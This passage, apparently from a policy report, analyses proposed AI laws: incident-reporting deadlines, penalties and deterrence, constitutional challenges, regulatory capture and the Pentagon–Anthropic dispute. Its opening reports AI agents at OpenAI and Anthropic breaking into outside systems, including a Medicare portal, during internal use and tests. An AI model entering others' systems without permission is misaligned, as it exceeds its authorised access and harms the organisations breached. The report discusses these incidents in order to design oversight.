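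OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By Australian dates, news of the breach took 92 days to reach that office. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government, and the last nine days passed inside the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

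A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. If OpenAI had had to report within 15 days of its discovery, the government would have heard by 27 August, after 69 days instead of 83. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, sets a 15-day limit, but the report would go to the US Department of Homeland Security. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, and probably not the Medicare breach either, because that agent was also internal.

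| Proposed duty | Medicare breach | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 15 days of discovery | Notice two weeks earlier | No change, since OpenAI disclosed it within a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act as introduced | Probably no report | No report |
| UK registers of computing customers | No change | No change |
| Hardware licences | No change if the chips were licensed | No change if the chips were licensed |
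| Whistleblower protection | Someone might have spoken up in August | Little time for it to matter |
| Evaluators inside the company | Earlier discovery if they reviewed what the agents did | Possibly a warning during the attack |

The longest delay occurred because OpenAI did not notice what its own agent had done, so the most useful duty would be to monitor agents while they work and keep the records. The White House accord already calls for signatories to monitor their models, but this is voluntary. Anthropic was also slow. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July, after reviewing its own tests, that its models had broken into three organisations in incidents dating back to April.

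A reporting law must also define an incident. California's law, as METR (2026) summarises it, is aimed at risks such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify. Yet minor incidents like this are the best early warning a regulator will get. Requiring a report of every mistake by every agent, however, would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A law could at least require a report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage and whether or not it happened during a test. That rule would have covered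 all these cases. The government would also need staff to read incoming reports at weekends.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The British registers would show officials which companies were renting large amounts of computing power, and often why. Rivals would value that list, because a sudden increase in a company's rentals can reveal a new model months before its release. Inspectors could collect much more, because they may copy any record they find. An AI company's records can include its training methods, its weights and its customers' conversations, some of them about illnesses or legal trouble. A government that stored all this would become a target for the spies who now try to break into the companies.

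ControlAI's draft limits the use of such information to carrying out the act and investigating or prosecuting offences under it. For example, a tax inspector could not use the computing registers to look for undeclared income. Inspectors must try to avoid disrupting lawful work and to protect legally privileged information and national security. That instruction does not mention trade secrets, and the draft sets no date by which officials must delete what they have copied. The home secretary may also share information from an annual report on international risks with any foreign government, if this would materially reduce the risk and safeguards are in place.

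Hardware checks could reduce how much information officials need. A group of chips could certify that Larkfield had used less than a permitted amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. This would protect trade secrets better than letting an inspector copy documents, but the same hardware could also let the state switch off Larkfield's computers. Until such hardware exists, Parliament could use simpler, legal protections. It could require officials to delete customers' conversations unless they are evidence of an offence, and make it a crime to leak a company's secrets. The draft has penalties for companies that hide information from the government but none for officials who misuse it.

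## What penalties would deter an AI company?

The penalties in these laws and bills range from a fine that a company could earn back in minutes to the loss of its whole business. To compare them, imagine a second company, Harwood, much larger than Larkfield, with revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies more on prison and dissolution than on fines. Tom's Guide reports that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. The Standard adds that some people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The British figures below come from ControlAI's May draft, and the S. 2938 figures come from the text published by the US Congress.

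| Law or bill | Fine on a company | What Harwood would pay | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The sponsors propose dissolution | The value of the company | Up to 20 years in prison, ten-year industry bans, forfeiture |
| UK draft: superintelligence or automated AI research | Up to £18 million or 10% of world turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day | Up to $4 billion, plus $5.5 million a day | Up to life in prison; forfeiture and destruction of weights, data and hardware |
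| UK draft: hiding information, obstructing inspectors or ignoring an order | No limit | No limit | Up to two years in prison |
| UK draft: failing to take precautions | The home secretary sets the amount and percentage later | Not yet fixed | None |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million a year | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is greater | Up to $1.2 billion | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
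| California | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The same | None |

The largest Californian fine is $1 million, which Harwood earns in about 13 minutes. The minimum fine in S. 2938 is $1 million a day, or 0.9% of Harwood's daily revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would owe the same amount, and after a year it would owe seven times its annual revenue. S. 2938 has no upper limit, so a court could fine Harwood more, but the bill does not direct the court to consider a company's size.

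### What a company could gain by breaking the law

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If q is the chance of punishment, F the size of the penalty and G the gain from the offence, a company that cares only about money will obey the law when the expected penalty, q × F, is greater than G, so F must be greater than G ÷ q.

The gain from breaking the rules varies widely from one duty to another. Suppose Harwood could save $20 million by skipping a risk assessment that the EU AI Act requires. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above 1.7%, so the European fine is probably large enough for duties of this kind. California's fine may be too small. If Harwood expected to lose $50 million in sales by reporting an accident, a fine of $1 million would not change its decision even if punishment were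 certain.

Breaking a pause could be worth far more. Suppose Harwood trains its next model secretly, releases it a year before its competitors have anything similar, and so increases its revenue by a quarter for two years. If half of the extra $20 billion is profit, Harwood gains $10 billion. The largest British fine, including a full year of daily fines, would be about $6 billion, so Harwood would still gain about $4 billion even if it were certain to be caught. With a one-in-three chance of punishment, the fine would have to be more than $30 billion, or three-quarters of a year's revenue, to deter it. If Harwood is worth $400 billion, however, the threat of dissolution would deter it once the chance of punishment rose above 2.5%.

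These figures are illustrative. Being first might be worth less than $10 billion because competitors often catch up within months. It might be worth much more if, as supporters of a ban fear, the first superintelligence would give its owner power over much of the economy, in which case no fine based on last year's turnover could match the gain.

Forfeiture, by contrast, takes away the gain. Under the British draft, the court must confiscate the weights and normally order their destruction, along with the training data, source code and hardware. But a complicated trial could easily take three years, and by then Harwood would have replaced the model and kept the profits. An order that stops the work within days would do more to reduce the gain, even without a conviction.

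The British fine has two further weaknesses. A laboratory that sells nothing has no turnover, so it would pay at most £18 million (roughly $24 million) even if it had spent $400 million on a training run. The draft also refers to the turnover of the convicted "person", a term that covers a company but does not expressly cover its group. Harwood could therefore put its riskiest research into a subsidiary with no customers, though prosecutors might be able to charge the parent as well. EU competition law avoids this problem by counting the whole group's turnover. Parliament could copy that rule and set a second minimum based on what the group spent on AI development.

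Raising the maximum fine doesn't always help, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, whether in fines or damages. John Coffee, a law professor, called this the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). Harwood could just about pay $30 billion, but a fine that was a similar multiple of revenue would bankrupt Larkfield.

### Certain punishment and severe punishment

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents many crimes.

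Most of that research concerns theft, violence and drugs. A burglar may act on impulse, but a company that trains a large model has to plan for months, take legal advice and get a budget approved. Executives also have more to lose than most burglars. The severity of a penalty therefore probably matters more to AI companies than to the offenders in Nagin's studies, though hardly anyone has tested this directly.

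The best evidence on companies comes from inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California, where officials had chosen some sites at random for safety inspections. Injuries at the inspected sites fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected sites, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Fines for safety violations are usually small, so the inspections themselves probably caused much of the drop. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime more generally. They found that single measures, such as a new law or a harsher punishment, had weak or inconsistent effects, and that governments got better results when they combined several measures.

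A dangerous AI experiment on a few dozen chips is much harder for an inspector to find than a missing guard on a saw. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. If illegal AI research were equally hard to detect, a penalty would have to be about three times the gain to deter companies, and more if some detected cases ended in acquittal.

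Severe penalties are also a poor substitute for detection in practice. The chief executive who breaks the law may have retired before the company pays the fine. Juries may be reluctant to convict if they think a sentence is far too harsh, and prosecutors may offer a deal rather than risk losing. Britain would therefore probably deter more violations by spending an extra £100 million on inspectors than by adding £100 million to the maximum fine.

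### Ending a company's existence

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines the "corporate death penalty" as forced dissolution, which cancels a company's charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes it more narrowly, as the loss of authorisation to operate. The difference matters most for companies with businesses besides AI. States, not the federal government, charter nearly all American companies, so if Google lost only a federal AI charter, it could continue to sell advertising. Full dissolution would also shut down its search engine and email.

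The best-known American company to go out of business after a prosecution was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Clients began to leave immediately. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Its sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years of probation.

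In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the judge had not properly told the jurors that they could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then nearly all of the firm's 28,000 American employees had left, and most of them had never worked on Enron. Unlike a fine, the breakup of a company cannot be reversed after a successful appeal, so a dissolution law should postpone the final order until the appeals are over and let the regulator halt dangerous work in the meantime.

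Andersen may be an exception. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. An auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation and its right to practise. An AI developer that needed a federal charter would also depend on a right the government could take away, so it might be more vulnerable than most companies Markoff studied.

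It is less clear whether a government would ever use the power. Since 1992 American regulators have been able to terminate a bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction, and bankers call this a death penalty too. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, it paid about $3 billion and accepted a limit on its growth in the United States, but it kept its charter. Closing a bank with millions of customers would have hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Dissolving an AI company whose models run in hospitals and government departments would do the same. If Harwood believes there is only a one-in-fifty chance that a conviction would lead to dissolution, its expected loss from that threat is $8 billion after conviction, not $400 billion, and lower still before conviction because it might escape detection.

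Dissolving a company could also spread the danger. A failed company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and a dangerous model might be its most valuable asset. The American bill deals with this by requiring forfeiture and having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But the researchers would still have their knowledge. Teams from Andersen moved to rival accounting firms in 2002, and Harwood's best engineers would probably move to other laboratories, possibly abroad.

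Coffee proposed a less destructive penalty called an equity fine. The company would issue new shares and give them to a public fund. If the fund then held 10% of Harwood, the existing shareholders would lose about $40 billion, enough to outweigh the $10 billion gain even if the chance of punishment were only one in three. Harwood would keep its cash and staff. The managers' own shares would also lose value, giving them a personal reason to obey. An equity fine would make the public a part-owner of a company that had just broken the law, so the legislature would have to decide whether the fund could vote its shares.

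### Who could go to prison

Fines are also limited because shareholders pay them while executives make the decisions. A chief executive who expects a large bonus for being first might accept a risk that is bad for the company. Prison changes this because executives have to serve the sentence themselves.

Among company staff, the American bill's prison terms apply to "decisionmakers". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) refers to "policymakers" at federally chartered AI companies. Either word clearly covers a chief executive who approves an illegal training run. It is less clear whether either covers the head of a research team who chooses the training method but cannot authorise the spending, and the statute should specify this.

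Under the British draft, by contrast, anyone who commits the main offence can go to prison, and seniority affects only the sentence. The judge must consider whether the offender had "executive or senior decision-making authority". The draft treats directors, and anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the relevant work, as having this authority. Directors include people who act as directors without the title, and shadow directors, whose instructions the board usually follows. An investor who effectively runs a laboratory from outside could be a shadow director. A researcher who leads the training of Larkfield's main model would probably also count as having senior authority.

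Both proposals punish recklessness, but the word's legal meaning varies. American criminal codes usually require a person to know about a serious risk and consciously disregard it. English courts have taken a similar view since *R v G* (2003), when the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the building might burn. The British draft is stricter, since a developer can be reckless simply by failing to give the risk "due consideration". Someone who never thought about superintelligence could therefore face a life sentence. This is severe, but under the usual rule a company would benefit from telling its engineers not to think about the risk.

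In America, knowledge might be easy to prove. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reports that the introduced text forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six precursor characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors' own press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, claims that models can already automate research to build smarter AI. An executive who kept such a model running after the law took effect could hardly claim ignorance of the risk. Because the text covers funding, an investor might be at risk too.

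If so many people are breaking the law on the day it takes effect, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge, and a company cannot easily protect itself by being careful. Casar has since suggested a narrower approach. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes, Reason reports. A narrower offence would make the threat of prison more credible if the bill defined it. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

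Junior staff in Britain would rely on the draft's defence for employees, and the accused has to "show" every part of it. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield maintains the software that feeds text to the chips. She can easily show that she had no criminal intention. But if colleagues had discussed the model's hacking scores in a chat channel she could read, she might fail to show that she could not reasonably have known about the offence. She would also have to show that she took all reasonable steps to prevent it, which is even odder, because someone who could not have known about an offence would have had little reason to do so. The drafters could require the prosecution to prove that a junior employee knew about the risk, and keep the present test for managers.

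The maximum sentence is also the same for very different acts. Section 18 applies the penalties for developing superintelligence to automated AI research, so a researcher who lets a model redesign its own experiments overnight could in theory get life. The economist George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) explains that if a small offence and a large one carry the same penalty, the penalty doesn't deter someone who has committed the small one from going on to commit the large one. Judges would presumably give this researcher far less than life, but a lower maximum for automated research would make that clear in advance.

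Even a law with long prison sentences may lead to few prosecutions. Brandon Garrett's *Too Big to Jail* (2014) found that no individual was charged in about two-thirds of the settlements it examined between American prosecutors and large companies. In 2013 the British Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior banker to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, and prosecutors appear never to have used the law. Responsibility in a large organisation is spread among many people, and each can say that someone else approved the decision. A law could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to name the executive responsible for each training run before it begins.

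### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The main American penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons is considerably harsher than 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar describe as similar to the existing penalties for that crime. Under 42 U.S.C. 2272, a person who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life, as well as a fine of up to $2 million.

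18 U.S.C. 832 sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for helping a foreign terrorist power with a programme for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The same section allows a life sentence for developing a radiological weapon, which is designed to release dangerous radiation.

A company breaking the pause is more comparable to someone operating a reactor or possessing nuclear material without a licence. Doing either wilfully usually carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or life if the offender intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The AI bill would allow up to twenty years for training a model no larger than some already on sale.

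The comparison with nuclear law is also misleading about fault. The nuclear offences require a person to act knowingly or wilfully, while the AI bill would punish recklessness. An engineer training a general-purpose model, unlike someone building a bomb, may not know what the result will be able to do. So the bill would set shorter sentences than nuclear law but require less fault to convict.

### Would careful researchers leave?

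Critics can argue that these penalties would drive away the people a government should want in a laboratory. A cautious researcher might move to another field to avoid even a small chance of prison, while an overconfident one would stay because he is sure that nothing will go wrong. The average laboratory would then become more reckless. A survey by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) offers some support for this argument. They asked business students and executives how likely they would be to break the law in various invented situations. The threat of punishment influenced those with few moral objections but hardly affected the rest. Harsh penalties may therefore frighten conscientious people while doing little to improve their behaviour.

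Fear of prosecution could also encourage concealment. Ignored warnings and test results would count against Larkfield in a British court, so a lawyer might advise it to run fewer tests, keep safety concerns out of emails and avoid asking a model questions with dangerous answers. The required precautions and protection for people who report their own accidents would limit this, but both depend on regulations the home secretary has yet to write.

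Supporters can reply that some of these researchers want the law. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the American bill with the comment that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change for the foreseeable future. The views of a few researchers are little evidence of how thousands of their colleagues would behave. Still, the threat of prison could help safety staff in arguments with their managers. Under the bill, a researcher who wants to delay a run because it might be dangerous could add that the person who approves it might go to prison.

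On balance, the objection is fairly weak against a law that imprisons only senior people who knew about the risk, because a careful junior researcher would not risk prison under it. The objection is much stronger against the British draft, under which that researcher might have to prove her innocence.

### Mistakes in the British draft

Some of the British penalties would work badly for more technical reasons. The draft sets a maximum of two years in prison for destroying records to hide an offence that carries life imprisonment, so a guilty executive would have good reason to delete the evidence. Prosecutors could instead charge the executive with perverting the course of justice, an older crime with a maximum of life, but raising the two-year limit would be simpler.

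The forfeiture rule makes no exception for innocent owners. If Larkfield rented its chips from a cloud company, the court would apparently have to confiscate them even if that company had done nothing wrong, and then destroy them unless they were needed as evidence. Chips are not dangerous once the weights have been erased, and a hospital or university could use them. The rule also covers only items connected with "an ASI system". Larkfield could be guilty of recklessly risking superintelligence without producing one, and its lawyers might argue that there was nothing to forfeit.

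The most basic mistake is in section 20, which sets the fine for failing to take the required precautions. It refers to an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection only sets out when the home secretary must review an assessment of the risks. The offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, the draft sets no penalty for the offence that developers would be most likely to commit. The version that Sobel introduced in September may have corrected the number. If not, MPs could correct it with a one-line amendment.

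If Parliament enacted the mistake, a judge might still be able to correct it. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that courts may correct an obvious drafting error when they are sure what Parliament meant. But it warned that courts may have to read criminal statutes more strictly, and Larkfield's lawyers would cite that warning.

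## Would such a law stand up in court, and who would check the regulator?

English judges may correct an obvious mistake in an Act of Parliament, but they cannot strike the act down. American judges can strike down an act of Congress that conflicts with the Constitution, and a developer facing dissolution would certainly ask them to. Its lawyers would probably argue that the law restricts speech, defines its crime too vaguely, gives a secretary too much power and destroys property without payment.

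### Is training a model a form of speech?

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a military export and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish the source code (the version people write and read) of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licence was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing before any court has found the publication unlawful. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the panel's decision is not binding precedent.

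In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It also held that the government may regulate what the code does if the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and the rule actually reduces them.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses them one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read *Bernstein* as denying object code protection. The panel left that question open, so their argument has less support in precedent than they suggest, though the comparison is reasonable.

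A developer's best reply starts with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated both creating and spreading information as speech. Larkfield chooses which texts its model learns from and trains it to answer in a certain way. A rule requiring a newspaper to get a licence to train its reporters would clearly affect speech. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects a model's output when a person uses the model to speak, though courts have not settled even that. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

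A training licence would probably survive, because it targets what a system can do to networks and laboratories. If a court did treat training as speech, the outcome would depend heavily on the details of the licence. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. A board that can refuse a licence by not responding, and that expects Larkfield to prove its model safe, would fail that test. The Supreme Court doesn't apply the test to permits issued without regard to what the applicant wants to say, so Congress should not base licence conditions on a model's opinions.

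Restrictions on publishing research are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A paper on faster training poses a much less direct threat than a bomb design, so a ban on publishing it would probably fail in court.

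### Is "superintelligence" too vague for a criminal law?

A criminal law must tell people what it forbids and give the police and prosecutors some standard to follow. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes carrying a "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court saw much less difficulty in having a jury decide whether a person's actual conduct was risky.

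Supporters of a ban have a good answer to the complaint that nobody can test for superintelligence. Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if nobody can say what fact must be proved, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. It is very hard to prove that a system could overthrow a government, but it is fairly clear what would have to be proved. The sponsors' press release of 23 September refers to exceeding human performance across "most domains", which is unclear because it doesn't specify which people or which domains. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar referred to "a broad range of domains or tasks", which is no clearer. Requiring recklessness helps only a little, since Larkfield can't weigh the risk of building something that the law has not identified.

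The definition that compares AI with human performance is therefore the part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act most likely to be struck down on this ground. The pause is much safer, because a developer can calculate whether a run will reach 10^25 operations, and because a court could strike out the definition while leaving the pause in force. Congress could also repair the definition by having the new department publish a list of tests and scores, and punishing only what developers do after it is published, though a cabinet secretary would then be deciding what counts as a crime.

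### How much may Congress leave to a secretary?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let officials fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it voted six to three to uphold a broad power to set telephone charges.

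*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the closest precedent for the AI bills. Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug, which made manufacturing it a crime, after finding that it posed an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court unanimously upheld the power. It left open whether Congress must give more guidance than usual when it lets officials define crimes, but found that this statute gave enough. A court would probably also uphold yearly changes to a compute threshold if the statute told the secretary to cover the models that could cause mass casualties, but it might not uphold a power to ban whatever the secretary considers too advanced. Several justices want a stricter rule, and a law that put the whole AI industry under one official would give them an attractive case for adopting one.

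Mark and Scher stress a related problem, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. A future president therefore couldn't create a licensing system by reinterpreting an old statute on trade or energy. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so if Congress wants the secretary's list of tests to count in court, it should say so in the statute.

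### Would the government have to pay for destroyed weights?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Secret weights are probably property, because *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets can be. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay farmers when it made them hand over part of their raisin crop. Larkfield could argue that a destroyed $400 million model is a much clearer loss than part of a raisin crop.

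But governments have long destroyed dangerous property without paying for it. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) upheld a Virginia law under which officials cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. The owners received nothing for the value of the trees, although they had done nothing wrong. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court also said that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that a new law may make their property worthless.

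The government would therefore rarely have to pay compensation for the destruction of superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want their department to supervise, least of all if a company had built the system in breach of the ban. A company that trained a model lawfully, years before the ban, would have a stronger claim, but it would probably still lose if the government could show real danger. The government would be more likely to owe payment if officials kept a copy for the army or a public laboratory, because that looks much more like taking the raisins. Congress could avoid years of litigation by repaying the training costs of models that were legal when their developers made them.

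### What British courts could do

A British court can declare an act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Ministers must tell Parliament whether their own bills are compatible. This duty doesn't cover a private member's bill like Sobel's, so MPs would have to check its compatibility more carefully themselves.

The most vulnerable provision is probably the one that requires an employee to "show" her innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a drug law that required a defendant to "prove" he did not know what he was carrying. Most of the judges read it as requiring only some evidence, after which the prosecution had to disprove his account. Courts could read the draft the same way, so that Larkfield's junior engineer would need only to offer some evidence of her innocence. Compensation is less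 of a problem, since the draft allows property to be destroyed only after a conviction, and Parliament can choose to pay, as it did when it banned most handguns in 1997.

Judges have more power over ministers' orders, which they can quash if the minister acted outside the law, unfairly or irrationally. In 2009 the Treasury shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of London's financial markets because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order because the Treasury had not given the bank a hearing and could not justify singling it out. A home secretary who suspended Larkfield's work, but not that of a rival with a similar model, would face the same objection. However, the court did not rule until 2013, and a win after four years would be of little use to an AI company.

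### How a licensing power can go wrong

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier to start since it was created in 1938. This is called regulatory capture, and it doesn't require bribery. The regulator hears from established firms regularly, hires their former staff and comes to see their methods as normal.

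Frontier AI has most of the conditions for regulatory capture. A few companies employ most of the people who understand the technology, and a licensing board would need their help to write its tests. The board might then require evidence that suits those companies' kind of model, which a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design could not provide. If an application costs $50 million, that is about 0.1% of Harwood's yearly revenue, but a quarter of the cash held by a start-up with $200 million in the bank. The board could make such favouritism easier to spot by publishing how long it takes to decide each application. But a low approval rate for newcomers doesn't by itself prove capture, because a safety regulator that admits few of them may be doing its job.

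Politicians can misuse licences more directly. In September 1972 President Nixon told his aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers including some of Nixon's associates tried to take over the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept them but spent heavily on lawyers. An AI company that depends on one licence for all its income would have even more reason to avoid offending a president.

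Enforcement can also be selective. If most leading models already break the ban, as Reason's account of the Sanders–Casar bill suggests, prosecutors could charge a critic and spare a donor. The critic would have little chance of challenging this in court, because under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) a defendant has to show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and acted from an improper motive. With only five or six frontier developers, the government could nearly always point to some difference between them.

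### The president can now dismiss the regulators

Congress used to protect regulators from this kind of pressure by putting them on commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to end that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. President Trump had fired its two Democratic members in 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people who use the president's executive power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent.

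The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The reasoning covers any body that issues binding rules, judges cases or sues companies, including a board that licensed AI. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove one of its governors. The Research Service reads that case as upholding the governors' protection on historical grounds, while Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the governor had not had a chance to argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could not rely on the Fed's history.

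The independent licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 would therefore have a weak claim to independence today. The ruling matters less for the Sanders–Casar bill, because a president could already dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will.

Congress can still make a commission hard for a president to control. According to the Research Service, Congress could set a minimum number of members for any decision, or require more than a simple majority. If an AI commission had five members and needed four votes to act, a president who fired the two members from the other party would leave it unable to act. Under a licensing law, that would stop all new approvals, so the industry would press the president to fill the seats. If the law instead let companies train until the commission objected, the firings would stop all enforcement, which a president who favoured the industry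 might welcome.

The Court also left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. An institute that only tested models and published the results might therefore have members protected from dismissal, while an official whom the president can dismiss decided on licences. That official could ignore a bad result, but would have to do so in public. Even the institute's protection is uncertain, because it depends on how far down the ranks the president's power to dismiss reaches. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* asks whether that power extends to scientific experts.

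Independence would not have solved every problem, since the Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission and still protected the airlines it regulated. But a president who can dismiss the people who license AI has a great deal of power over companies whose products many voters use every day.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how American courts handle this kind of power. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial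 dealings with the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported him saying that the armed forces would not be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". In March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic challenged each label in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
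|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court had to find | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Did good motives matter? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, pointed out that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which did not look like "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The Washington majority counted the Pentagon's interest in a deal in the government's favour. Officials had kept pursuing one after Anthropic publicly called for limits on AI, so the majority concluded that they had acted because of the contract and not to punish the company's opinions.

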